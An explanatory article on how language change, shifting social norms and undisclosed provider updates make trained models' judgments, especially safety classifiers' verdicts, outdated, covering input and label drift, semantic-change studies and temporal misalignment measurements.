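# How quickly changes in language and social norms make trained models' judgments unreliable

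## What can change after a model's training ends

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment should come next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing that ends at some date. After that date, people coin words, give old words new uses and change their minds about what is acceptable, while the trained model stays the same. This mismatch matters most when the model is used to judge text, for example to decide whether a comment is abusive or a request is dangerous. How quickly those judgments become unreliable depends on what has changed, and researchers use the word "drift" for several different kinds of change.

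### Training and the cutoff

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over the collected text and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights to make the model behave as intended. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the post-training of Claude Fable 5.1 aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written "constitution".

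A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. Claude Fable 5.1 came out in September 2026 with a June cutoff, and Anthropic's *Models overview* also lists June 2026 for the newer Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a cutoff of April 30, 2026. By early December, these cutoffs were five to seven months old.

A single cutoff date overstates how current a model's knowledge is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training text up to July 2025, but Anthropic's *Choosing a model* guide describes its knowledge as most reliable only up to January of that year. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on 1,713 questions about news events and looked for dates at which the scores suddenly fell. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and close to zero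 afterwards, although its declared cutoff was January 2025. Some of that fall reflects refusals, because developers also train models to decline questions about recent events. *Dated Data* (2024) traces similar gaps to faulty removal of duplicate pages and to web crawls that carry a recent date but contain much older text.

Developers could keep training a released model on new text, but they seldom make major updates that way. Pęzik and colleagues say this is because continued training is impractical for very large models and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new material damages what the model had already learned. Developers usually leave the weights unchanged and release a successor. Meanwhile, they can supply recent facts as text for the model to read, which doesn't alter its weights. For example, the standing instructions for Claude Opus 5, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison,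 include a notice about events after its cutoff.

### How text becomes a verdict

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. In *No Time Like the Present*, Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022) built such classifiers for the comment section of a large German newspaper. Their software reduced each comment to weighted counts of 3,000 common words and word pairs, then searched for the formula that best reproduced the human moderators' decisions. A word outside those 3,000 has no effect on the result.

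A general language model can do the same job if someone gives it the comment, a standard and a question such as "Is this abusive?" The model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j. If "yes" scores two points higher than "no", it is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely. Developers also use models this way to judge other models. Anthropic (2026) has one Claude model grade the even-handedness of another's answers to 1,350 pairs of political requests.

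Whichever design the developer picks, the verdict depends on the text, any instructions and the fixed weights, so the same comment with the same instructions will get the same verdict in 2029 as in 2026, apart from some random variation.

### Kinds of change

The most visible change is a new word, such as "doomscrolling". An old word can also take on a new meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "ice", which now also stands for petrol and diesel vehicles. A word's emotional charge can change while its meaning stays the same, as when certain terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the Covid-19 pandemic. The pandemic also brought a new topic into newspaper comments, where "quarantine" suddenly became common in its ordinary sense.

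Norms can change while vocabulary stays the same, as when the people a slur once targeted reclaim it and others stop hearing it as an insult when members of that group use it. Written rules can also change on their own. Justen and colleagues mention new hate-speech regulations and a manager's decision to raise the threshold for rejecting comments. When such a decision takes effect, the right label for some comments changes even though neither the language nor public opinion has changed.

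"Gammon" went through several of these changes at once. In Britain the word means cured pork from the hind leg. In 2017 a children's author posted a picture of nine members of a television debate audience and called them "the Great Wall of Gammon", and the word spread as an insult for older white men, flushed with anger, who hold right-wing views and typically support Brexit. Di Bonaventura and colleagues identify changes in its meaning (from food to insult), topic (towards politics) and polarity (towards the negative). A dispute about norms followed, in which critics called the word a racial slur because it refers to skin colour and defenders said that it mocks an attitude. A platform that forbids attacks on skin colour has to decide whether the word is allowed, perhaps by rewriting its rule.

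"Gammon" still means ham as well, so a filter that simply blocked the word would delete recipes. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) use the term "polysemy retention" for words that gain a derogatory sense and keep the old one, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". Models can wrongly favor either sense. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that classifiers lean on the older sense because their training data holds more examples of it. This is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate that cause. Franzese and colleagues describe the opposite bias, in which language models tend to treat words that are offensive today as if they had always been so. To keep that bias out of their own word list, they hid each word from the model and showed it only the dictionary definitions.

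### Input drift and label drift

Let x be a piece of text and y its right label. P(x) is the probability that a given text turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right label once the text is known. The second quantity can lie between 0 and 1 because careful readers disagree. Together they describe everything a classifier faces:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x)

Any change in the joint distribution P(x, y) must therefore come from a change in P(x), called input drift, a change in P(y|x), called label drift, or both. Justen and colleagues use the older names "virtual" and "real" concept drift.

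Take the comment "What a gammon!" on a newspaper's website, with invented numbers:

| | 5% of readers find it abusive, as before | 70% of readers now find it abusive |
|---|---|---|
| **Still 1 comment in 100,000** | No drift | Label drift: the insult has caught on, but people write the comment no more often |
| **Now 50 comments in 100,000** | Input drift: a Christmas recipe page has drawn in more cooks | Both: the insult has caught on and people use it often |

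Suppose the classifier correctly accepted this comment at the start. If only the recipe page has changed, the classifier accepts the comment fifty times as often and is right each time. Input drift can still lower its average accuracy by bringing in texts that it would always have misjudged but had never received. Label drift, unlike input drift, turns a correct verdict on a given text into a mistake, because the classifier keeps accepting the same three words after most readers have come to find them abusive. An old test set will not reveal this problem until someone relabels its texts, because its labels are as old as the ones the classifier was trained on.

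New words and topics mostly produce input drift, while new norms and rules produce label drift. A new meaning usually produces both. The boundary between them also depends on how much text the classifier receives. If x includes the article above the comment, then "What a gammon!" under a recipe and the same words under a political report are different inputs, each with a fairly stable label, so some of the label drift becomes input drift. The two are hard to separate in real data, and Di Bonaventura and colleagues do not try to.

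### When the provider changes the system

People who use a model over the internet cannot be sure that it stays the same, as the discussion so far has assumed. Patterson, South and colleagues (2026), in *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, distinguish linguistic drift from "model version drift", in which the provider replaces or updates the model and its output changes even though people's language has not. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see and that the provider does not disclose. This includes an undisclosed change to a safety classifier, even if the main model's weights stay the same. Under Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* policy, for instance, the weights behind a model's ID never change, but the safety classifiers and other software around the model can.

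The online services that run trained models change often enough to matter for any measurement that lasts months. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 of these services for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found nine likely changes across 14 services hosted by Fireworks and 11 across 71 hosted by Chutes. Their method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware.

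Rerunning the system on saved comments helps to identify what changed. If a comment now consistently gets a different verdict, somebody has changed the system. If the verdict is the same but people no longer agree with it, the labels have drifted.

### Knowing a norm and endorsing it

If a model is asked what share of 25-year-olds think it is rude to phone someone without messaging first, its answer may be out of date. That is a question of fact about a population. To judge whether a colleague who phoned unannounced behaved badly, the model has to apply some standard, and it may apply an older one even if it has just given the correct share. Here, a model "endorses" a norm if its verdicts follow that norm, whether or not it has any inner conviction.

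Pretraining text carries most of the information about what people think, while post-training towards a document such as Claude's constitution does much to determine which standards the assistant applies. A web search can correct an outdated figure on public opinion, but the correct figure does not by itself change the assistant's standards. A departure from majority opinion is not necessarily a fault, since the developer may have intended it.

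After training ends, a model can fail to recognise a new word, misjudge what people now think, or apply values that people no longer share. Evidence of one failure is not evidence of the others.

### Precision, recall, F1 and the base rate

Researchers usually score a classifier on precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low. Many studies report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes.

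F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of items in the sample that belong to the class sought. Imagine a classifier that catches 80% of abusive comments and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and give it 20,000 comments. At the German newspaper, moderators rejected about 6.5% of comments. At that rate 1,300 of the 20,000 are abusive and 18,700 are clean. The classifier catches 1,040 of the abusive comments, misses 260 and wrongly flags 935 clean ones. Its precision is 1,040 ÷ 1,975, or 0.53, and its F1 is 0.64. The same classifier gets very different scores on other samples:

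| Base rate | Abusive comments caught | Clean comments flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8,000 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 6.5% | 1,040 | 935 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 160 | 990 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

Justen and colleagues, like many researchers, balanced their data so that half the comments were abusive. That is a reasonable way to train and compare classifiers, but the resulting F1 is a poor measure of performance on the comments the newspaper actually receives. On those comments, F1 can also fall from one year to the next merely because abuse has become rarer.

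### Decay curves, half-life and lag

A decay curve plots a model's performance against the time since its training data ends. If performance falls by the same proportion every year, one number describes the whole curve. That number is the half-life h, the time in which the score halves:

S(t) = S(0) × (1/2)^(t/h)

Here S(t) is the score after t years. The formula heads towards zero, whereas a real classifier tends to level off at some floor, so it suits the early years best. It also assumes steady change. Justen and colleagues distinguish gradual from abrupt drift, and cite a study in which outdated classifiers of opinions about vaccines suddenly lost about 20% of their performance in early 2020. Compare two imaginary classifiers, one that decays steadily with a half-life of four years and one that holds its score until a shock late in its second year:

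| Years after cutoff | F1 with steady decay | F1 with one sudden shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

A researcher who tested both classifiers only at the start and after two years would get identical results and calculate a half-life of four years for each. For the classifier affected by the shock, that half-life wrongly implies a loss in the first year and predicts a score of 0.40 in the fourth year, when the true score is still 0.57.

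Lag is how many years behind the present a model's picture of language or attitudes is. Suppose approval of some practice has risen by two points a year and stands at 60% in 2026, but a model puts it at 52%. That answer would have been right in 2022, so the model's lag is four years, even if its cutoff was last June. Lag depends on the pace of change as well as the size of the error. Where opinion moves by half a point a year, the same eight-point error is a lag of sixteen years, and where opinion has not moved at all, an error cannot be expressed as a lag.

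## How fast words and their meanings change

Speakers take thousands of years to replace a language's most basic words, but an insult can catch on within weeks. How quickly a model's judgments become outdated therefore depends on which part of the language they involve.

### Core vocabulary

In the mid-twentieth century the American linguist Morris Swadesh drew up lists of basic meanings, such as "two", "tail" and "water", for which almost every language has a word. Linguists use these lists to see how often speakers have replaced a word with an unrelated one. English "two" and Spanish "dos" descend from the same ancestor, but "tail" and "cola" do not, so at least one language has replaced its word for a tail.

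Pagel, Atkinson and Meade (2007), in *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution*, compared the words for 200 meanings across 87 Indo-European languages. Frequently used words had lasted longer than rarely used ones, and frequency of use accounted for about half of the variation in how quickly words were replaced. Rose (2007), in *Most all words replaced in 2000 years*, quotes half-lives for a sample of 200 meanings: about 2,000 years for most words and more than 10,000 years for a few. A word has a 50% chance of being replaced within its half-life.

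The half-life formula converts these figures into an expected loss over a model's lifetime. If a word has a half-life of h years, the chance that speakers replace it within t years is:

1 − (1/2)^(t/h)

A word with a half-life of 2,000 years has a 0.17% chance of being replaced within five years. If every word on a list of 200 meanings had this half-life, about one would be replaced every fourteen years on average. For a word with a half-life of 10,000 years, the five-year chance is 0.03%.

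The link with frequency is weaker in some other data. *The role of frequency of use in lexical change* examines 1,147 pairs of related words in Latin and Spanish and 1,231 in ancient and modern Greek, and scores each pair on a six-point scale from regular sound change to borrowing. It finds only a weak negative correlation between frequency and change. But even if the half-lives were wrong by a factor of ten, a model five years past its cutoff would still know nearly all the basic words. The half-lives leave out changes in meaning, such as when "snowflake" became an insult while remaining the word for a flake of snow.

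### Measuring a change of meaning

When a word's meaning changes but its form doesn't, researchers have to infer the change from the words around it. *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky, 2016) does this for six collections of text in English, French, German and Chinese, most covering about 200 years.

They first divided each collection into decades and trained a separate set of word vectors on each one. A word vector is a list of numbers, 300 of them in this case, that captures which other words tend to occur nearby. A program called word2vec reads the text and adjusts the numbers so that each word's vector predicts its neighbours, here the words up to four places away on either side:

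p(c | w) ∝ exp(**w** · **c**)

The left-hand side is the probability of finding the word c near the word w. On the right, **w** · **c** is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two words' vectors. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "dog" and "cat", have similar vectors.

The second step is to align the decades. Training settles how close words are to one another, but the whole arrangement can come out facing any direction, like two accurate maps with north at different edges. Hamilton and colleagues therefore look for the rotation Q that brings one decade's table of vectors, W(t), as close as possible to the next decade's table:

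minimise ‖Q W(t) − W(t+1)‖

The last step is to measure how far each word has moved, using the cosine distance between its vectors in the two decades, **a** and **b**. This distance is 1 − (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|), where |**a**| and |**b**| are the vectors' lengths. It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

"Broadcast" once meant scattering seed and took on its radio sense from about 1920. The following example uses invented vectors of two numbers each, and assumes that the 1990s vectors came out a quarter turn away from the earlier ones:

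| Word | 1900s | 1990s, as trained | 1990s, after rotation | Distance before rotation | Distance after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seed | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| transmit | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| broadcast | (0.96, 0.28) | (−0.96, 0.28) | (0.28, 0.96) | 1.84 | 0.46 |

Without the rotation, all three words seem to have changed. After it, only "broadcast" has moved, away from "seed" and towards "transmit".

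Hamilton and colleagues checked the method on 28 changes that dictionaries and earlier research had already documented. Word2vec got the direction of every change right when it used the largest English collection. It did less well at finding changes on its own. The researchers judged that only seven of the ten words it ranked as having changed most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s had really changed. One was "wanting", which used to mean "lacking" and now mostly expresses desire. "Romance" was a false alarm caused by advertisements on the covers of some of the novels.

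### Two proposed laws and an artefact

Hamilton and colleagues then asked which words change fastest. They fitted a relation of this form:

rate of change ∝ frequency^β × polysemy^γ

Polysemy is the number of senses a word has. Dictionaries differ in how they count senses, so the researchers used the variety of contexts in which a word appears as a substitute. By this measure, "yet" and "even" are highly polysemous, while "sweater" and "postage" are not.

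Hamilton and colleagues found that frequent words changed more slowly, which they called the law of conformity. The fitted exponent for frequency, β, ranged from −1.24 to −0.30, depending on the language and collection. Words with more varied uses changed faster when frequency was held constant, which they called the law of innovation. The exponent for variety of use, γ, ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. The researchers rescaled the change scores to a standard spread before fitting, so the exponents show the direction and strength of each relation but cannot be read directly as a percentage change per decade.

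*Outta Control* (Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall, 2017) showed that much of the law of conformity, the pattern in which rarer words change meaning faster, appears even when no meaning has changed. The study shuffled English fiction from 1900 to 1999 so that each shuffled decade contained an even mixture of text from all ten real ones. The correlation between frequency and measured change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones. If the law held strongly, it would be a problem for safety classifiers, because slurs and slang are rare in most text.

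The cause is sampling noise. Suppose that x and y are a word's vectors in two random samples of text from the same year, each scaled to length 1. Then:

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2(x · y) = 2 × cosine distance

The average of ‖x − y‖² is also twice the total variance of the vector's numbers, which means that:

expected cosine distance = sum of the variances

The measured change is greater than zero whenever a word's vectors vary between samples, even if the word means the same in both. A rare word appears in fewer contexts, so chance affects its vector more and the word appears to change more.

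Some of the effect remains. Frequency explained 67% of the variation in change scores in the real decades and 56% in the shuffled ones. Adding polysemy raised those figures to 68% and 60%, so the two factors together explained only eight percentage points more in the real decades. With simpler word vectors that are less affected by the artefact, frequency alone explained 8% in the real decades and nothing in the shuffled ones. Change scores were also higher on average in the real decades, so the method does detect genuine change. Dubossarsky and colleagues conclude that frequency probably plays a small role.

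Hamilton and colleagues chose word2vec partly because they expected it to avoid this bias. Dubossarsky and colleagues did not use it in their main comparison, but they report similar results for it on repeated samples from a single year. *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts*, a survey of the field by Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues (2018), still treated the existence of such laws as an open question. Neither proposed law is well enough established to predict how soon a particular slur will change.

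Newer methods, which produce a vector for each occurrence of a word instead of one per word and decade, have a related problem. *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection* (2022) lists the ten words with the highest change scores over five decades of American text. None is a textbook case of semantic change, and some had only appeared in new contexts. A developer who took every high score for a new meaning would mistake input drift for label drift.

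### The broadening of harm

Words for harm matter more to a safety classifier than most of the words in these collections. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam proposed that concepts such as abuse, bullying and trauma had broadened over the previous half-century, a process he called "concept creep". *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) distinguishes horizontal expansion, in which people apply a concept to new kinds of harm, from vertical expansion, in which they apply it to milder harm.

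*Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology* (Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam, 2019) tested whether the meanings of "addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" had broadened over four decades. "Harassment" and "trauma" moved towards more psychological meanings. "Bullying" came to focus more on the victim and spread to new settings such as the workplace.

The evidence is better for horizontal expansion than for vertical expansion. According to the 2024 framework, studies of academic psychology found that the meanings of "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma" had broadened. Researchers tested for vertical expansion by checking whether words had moved into less emotionally intense contexts, and found mixed results for "anxiety", "depression", "grief", "stress" and "trauma".

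Psychologists' usage may also differ from everyone else's. Haslam theorizes that the broader concepts spread from academic writing into public use. In *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, Vylomova and Haslam (2021) tested this by training models on general text as well as psychology text, so they could compare the size and timing of the changes.

Changes in meaning usually affect the comment a model judges, but they can also affect the standard it applies. Suppose a platform forbids "bullying" and a developer asks a language model whether a message breaks that rule. The message comes from a manager who repeatedly leaves one employee out of meetings and is writing to the others about it. If the model learned "bullying" mostly from older writing about schoolchildren, it may accept the message even though every word in it is familiar. When a concept broadens, the correct label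 can change even for texts that never name it.

This happens more slowly than changes in slang. The studies cover decades and give no reliable yearly rate, so there is little reason to expect a large change between one model release and the next. The effect could still build up in a classifier used for many years, or be present from the start if most of the training text is old.

### How quickly adults adopt new meanings

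A model can lag somewhat behind current language and still be as reliable as a person, because people also take time to learn new meanings. Adults may keep the meanings they learned when young, so that the language changes only as new generations replace old ones, or speakers of all ages may adopt new meanings together.

*Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon* (Kamath, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested these possibilities on 7.9 million speeches from the US Congress between 1873 and 2010. Every speech is dated, and the researchers could look up each speaker's age. They started with about 100 words that had probably changed meaning, hid each occurrence, and had a language model suggest ten replacements. For "articles", suggestions such as "items" and "goods" indicate physical objects, while "papers" and "stories" indicate journalism. By grouping the suggestions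 this way, the researchers identified 163 senses of 81 words.

For each sense, Kamath and colleagues estimated the chance that a speaker would use the word in that sense in a given year. Leaving out the terms for individual speakers and sessions, their model is:

probability of the sense = σ(f(year − α × age))

Here f is a smooth curve that follows the rise or fall of the sense, and σ converts its value into a probability. The number α measures the effect of age. If α is 0, people of all ages change together. If α is 1, year − α × age equals the speaker's year of birth, which never changes, so each person keeps the usage of their generation.

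The average estimate of α was 0.13 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.16), which puts a speaker of 60 about two and a half years behind a speaker of 40. For individual senses, 90% of the statistically significant estimates lay between −0.09 and 0.39. With the same 20-year age gap, this range runs from the older speaker being nearly two years ahead to being about eight years behind. Older speakers led the adoption of some senses, including the use of "satellite" for a country under another's control.

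In the same formula, an α of 0.13 means that an adult's usage advances by about 0.87 years for each calendar year. The usage stored in a trained model's fixed weights does not advance, as if α were 1. Three years after its cutoff, a model that began fully up to date would be three years behind, slightly more than the 2.6 years by which the average 60-year-old speaker trails a 40-year-old. The model may still work out a word's new sense from the surrounding text.

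Cain and Ryskin (2025), in *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They asked adults aged 18 to 33 and 63 to 92 how closely pairs of words were related. Some of the words had changed meaning between the 1950s and the 1990s. Both age groups rated these words as closer to their neighbours in meaning from the 1990s than to those from the 1950s, and to the same extent. Because the two sets of neighbours are forty years apart, the experiment shows that older adults had updated their understanding of the words, but not how many years this took.

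Both studies probably overstate how well people keep up with slang. Members of Congress are at least 25, and Kamath and colleagues note that adolescents usually start linguistic changes. Cain and Ryskin showed people isolated pairs of words, which can hide a newer sense. Younger and older people may both link "unicorn" with "horse" even if only the younger ones know it also means a very successful startup. Cain and Ryskin also leave open whether abrupt changes, such as the new meaning of "tweet", produce larger differences between age groups.

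A 60-year-old moderator may therefore be only a few years behind on ordinary political vocabulary but much further behind on what teenagers call one another. *Computational modeling of semantic change* (2023) describes youth slang as unknown to most people. A fair comparison between a classifier and a human on a teenagers' forum would use someone who reads that forum.

### Slang, politics and sudden events

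Linguists have long described slang as short-lived, but nobody seems to have measured its half-life as they have for core vocabulary. If the half-life were ten years, 29% of the slang terms in use today would be gone in five years, compared with 82% if it were two years. Even a reliable figure would cover only the terms that disappear, and a classifier also has to deal with new ones.

How people make slang is better documented. Wu and Sun (2025), in *How do Language Models Generate Slang*, analysed 9,115 entries from the Online Slang Dictionary and found a fairly even balance between newly coined terms and existing words with new meanings. A developer can look for new terms by listing unknown words, but that list will not include existing words whose meanings have changed. The dictionary's entries also lean heavily towards sex and profanity, which safety classifiers often have to judge.

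New words can change meaning almost as soon as they appear. Kutuzov and colleagues mention a study of "detweet", which came to mean either deleting something from Twitter or avoiding tweeting altogether. They also describe research that tracked changes in Twitter language month by month. Both examples are more than a decade old, so rapid change online is not new.

Online and written language can also spread into speech within a few years. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson and Galpin (2025) found that words associated with language models became moderately more common in unscripted spoken English after 2022, while a comparison set of synonyms showed no significant trend. They do not know whether exposure to AI caused the increase. The increase is input drift, since only the frequency of the words changed.

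People can deliberately change what a political term means. Bleich, AlZubaidy and colleagues (2025), in *The politics of language*, trace how "woke" began among Black Americans as encouragement to stay aware of injustice and how the political right then turned it into a term of disapproval. They call this "politicized pejoration", which weakens opponents by making one of their words negative. Such deliberate changes need not follow the pace of ordinary semantic change.

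A word may also have no single current meaning for a model to learn. *Words are Malleable* (2017) uses the vector method to compare parties instead of decades, drawing on British parliamentary debates from the Thatcher period. The paper suggests that Labour and Conservative politicians gave even words with few senses different meanings by surrounding them with different emotional language. A model that matches one party's current usage can therefore misread the other's, even if it is up to date.

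Major events can change many word associations at once. In *How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language*, Guo, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2021) compared word vectors trained on English tweets from April, May and June 2020 with vectors from tweets written before 2017. "Hero" had moved away from "veteran" and "superman" and towards "frontliner". "Racism" had moved away from "sexism" and "homophobia" and towards words about hostility to Asian people, a shift that peaked in April and declined mildly over the next two months.

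Part of this difference comes from the choice of tweets. Guo and colleagues compared tweets with the hashtags "covid19" or "coronavirus" with tweets on all subjects, so some words would have appeared alongside different words even if nobody had changed how they used them. They also did not use a shuffled control, which Dubossarsky and colleagues recommend. The comparison between the three months is less affected by topic and showed smaller differences.

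Kutuzov and colleagues distinguish a "cultural shift", a change in a word's associations, from "linguistic drift", the slow change of its core meaning. The changes in "racism" and "hero" by June 2020 were cultural shifts, since both words kept their core meanings. A cultural shift often leaves the correct label for a message unchanged. Slurs are an exception because their associations are a large part of what makes them abusive. Guo and colleagues cite a separate study that trained new word vectors every week after the outbreak and observed more anti-Chinese slurs appearing. A classifier whose training data ended in late 2019 would have had no examples of slurs coined for the pandemic, but within months it would have been judging messages that contained them.

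### The rate that matters for a verdict

An average over the whole vocabulary weights every word equally, but a classifier's mistakes depend on the words that determine its decisions. If r is the chance that a word changes in meaning or emotional charge within a year, and s is the share of decisions that depend on that word, then the share of decisions exposed to change is the sum of s × r over all words.

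Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum's members use 10,000 words. Fifty are slurs, slang terms and political labels, each with a 20% chance of changing in a year. The other 9,950 each have a 0.05% chance. About 15 words change in the year, or 0.15% of the vocabulary. But if 30% of abusive comments depend on one of the fifty volatile words, changes in those words affect 6% of abusive comments, which is forty times the rate for the whole vocabulary.

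The model would still judge some of those comments correctly, because a word's new meaning may be as abusive as the old one, or the rest of the comment may make the right judgment clear. The calculation also assumes that the volatile words change independently, but an election or an epidemic can change many of them in the same month, which would put a sudden step in the decay curve.

The historical studies are likely to miss new or short-lived slang. Hamilton and colleagues left out any word that occurred 500 times or fewer in either of the decades they compared, because rarer words gave too little evidence. Their sources were largely published books, where new slang is scarce. Measuring by the decade also obscures a term that rises and falls within three years. These choices were sensible for studying the history of a language, but they make the results a poor guide to when a moderation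 model needs new data.

Changes over decades probably matter most for a model that judges ordinary prose by a stable standard. If its rules use words such as "harassment", developers also need to check whether people still apply those words to the same conduct. For a filter on a forum full of slang and political argument, the relevant period is months to a few years. The best evidence would come from repeated measurements of the words its verdicts depend on.

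## How tests on dated text measure a model's decline

Researchers test models on text whose date is known to see how performance varies with temporal misalignment, the gap in time between the text a model learned from and the text it is used or tested on. These tests come closer to measuring the mistakes a model makes because words have changed, which a count of the changed words does not show.

In the basic experiment, researchers sort a collection of text by date, train a model on everything up to a certain point and test it on later periods. Because some periods are harder than others, they also train a second model of the same design on text from the test period. If the old model does badly on text from 2022, and so does a model trained on other text from 2022, the cause is the difficulty of the text rather than the old model's age.

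### Excess loss

A language model's loss on a text is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, define the excess loss as:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

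The last term is the loss of a model trained on the test year itself. Here is an example with invented numbers, with the excess loss in brackets:

| Training year | Loss on 2016 text | Loss on 2019 text | Loss on 2022 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.00 (0) | 3.10 (0.10) | 3.02 (0.22) |
| 2019 | 3.06 (0.06) | 3.00 (0) | 2.91 (0.11) |
| 2022 | 3.13 (0.13) | 3.07 (0.07) | 2.80 (0) |

The 2016 model keeps getting worse relative to an up-to-date model, even though its raw loss rises by 2019 and then falls almost to its original level by 2022. The raw loss falls after 2019 because the 2022 text is easier for all three models to predict than the 2019 text. Many papers report perplexity, e^L, instead of the loss L. An excess loss of 0.22 means the old model's perplexity is e^0.22 ≈ 1.25 times the up-to-date model's.

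The difficulty of web text has changed. Thomas and colleagues found that documents in three large web collections have become longer and more compressible since 2013, and more compressible text is generally easier to predict.

Excess loss can be positive even when the old model's score has held steady, because newer training data can make a better score possible. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, a 2021 paper, separates this case from actual deterioration. It finds that classifiers built on pretrained models do not deteriorate on every task, although retraining can still improve them. To judge whether a filter still meets its standard, users should therefore track the filter's own score over time, with some check on the difficulty of the test text. Excess loss is more useful for deciding whether a replacement would do better.

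### Two years of news

In *Mind the Gap* (2021), Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind reported an early version of this experiment. They trained the older model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, a thousand from each month. They trained the comparison model on the same amount of text, including other documents from those two years.

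| Collection | Share of the comparison model's training text from 2018–2019 | Perplexity, comparison model | Perplexity, older model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT (news) | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews (news) | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The largest of these increases, 16%, corresponds to an excess loss of about 0.15. The rows differ partly because the comparison model for CustomNews had seen far more text from the test period than the other two had. The gap widened over the two years in all three collections, and Lazaridou and colleagues saw the same pattern in German news.

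The older model fell behind fastest on proper nouns and numbers. It poorly predicted names such as "Bolsonaro" and "Khashoggi", as well as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter", terms from debates in which public attitudes were changing. It also fell behind faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics.

Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words that were common in the test documents but either missing from the training text or at least five times rarer there. The older model's perplexity on these words was 110, compared with 22 for all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document. The second time, it was 76 if the first occurrence was still within the text the model could take into account, because the model could then copy the word. If the first occurrence was further back, perplexity was about 2,700. However, a model can repeat a word without understanding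 it, and several of the examples are names, such as "Ardern" and "Novichok", not slang.

A model with 60% more parameters (adjustable weights) predicted the test documents better but fell behind at the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller model with recent training data had overtaken it. Both were tiny by current standards, at 287 and 448 million parameters, so these results may not hold for today's models.

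### How the rate depends on the task

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can get worse at that without making more wrong decisions. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured decisions instead. They further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on eight tasks, seven of them classification tasks. For each task, they kept the test set fixed and varied the period of the training data, so that a change in the test's difficulty could not be mistaken for a change in the model.

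Their most extreme case was guessing whether an American politician who wrote a tweet was a Republican or a Democrat. These are the macro F1 scores, multiplied by 100:

| | Tested on 2015 tweets | Tested on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on 2015 tweets** | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| **Trained on 2020 tweets** | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The 2015 classifier scores 48.4 on tweets from 2020, 43.0 points lower than on tweets from its own year. But the 2020 tweets were also harder for the up-to-date classifier, which scored only 78.0. The loss from temporal misalignment is therefore 78.0 − 48.4 = 29.6 points, about two-thirds of the 43.0-point drop.

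To summarise a task in one number, Luu and colleagues calculate the following for each test period t and training period t′:

D(t′→t) = −[S(t′→t) − S(t→t)] × sign(t′ − t)

S is the score, and the sign is −1 if the training data is older than the test and +1 if it is newer. Losses from old training data then appear as negative numbers and losses from newer data as positive ones, so a single rising line can be fitted through both. Its slope, averaged over the test periods, gives the points lost per year of misalignment:

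| Task | Points lost per year |
|---|---|
| Party of a politician, from a tweet | 7.72 |
| Publisher of a news article | 5.46 |
| Summarising news (scored by overlap with a reference summary) | 1.38 |
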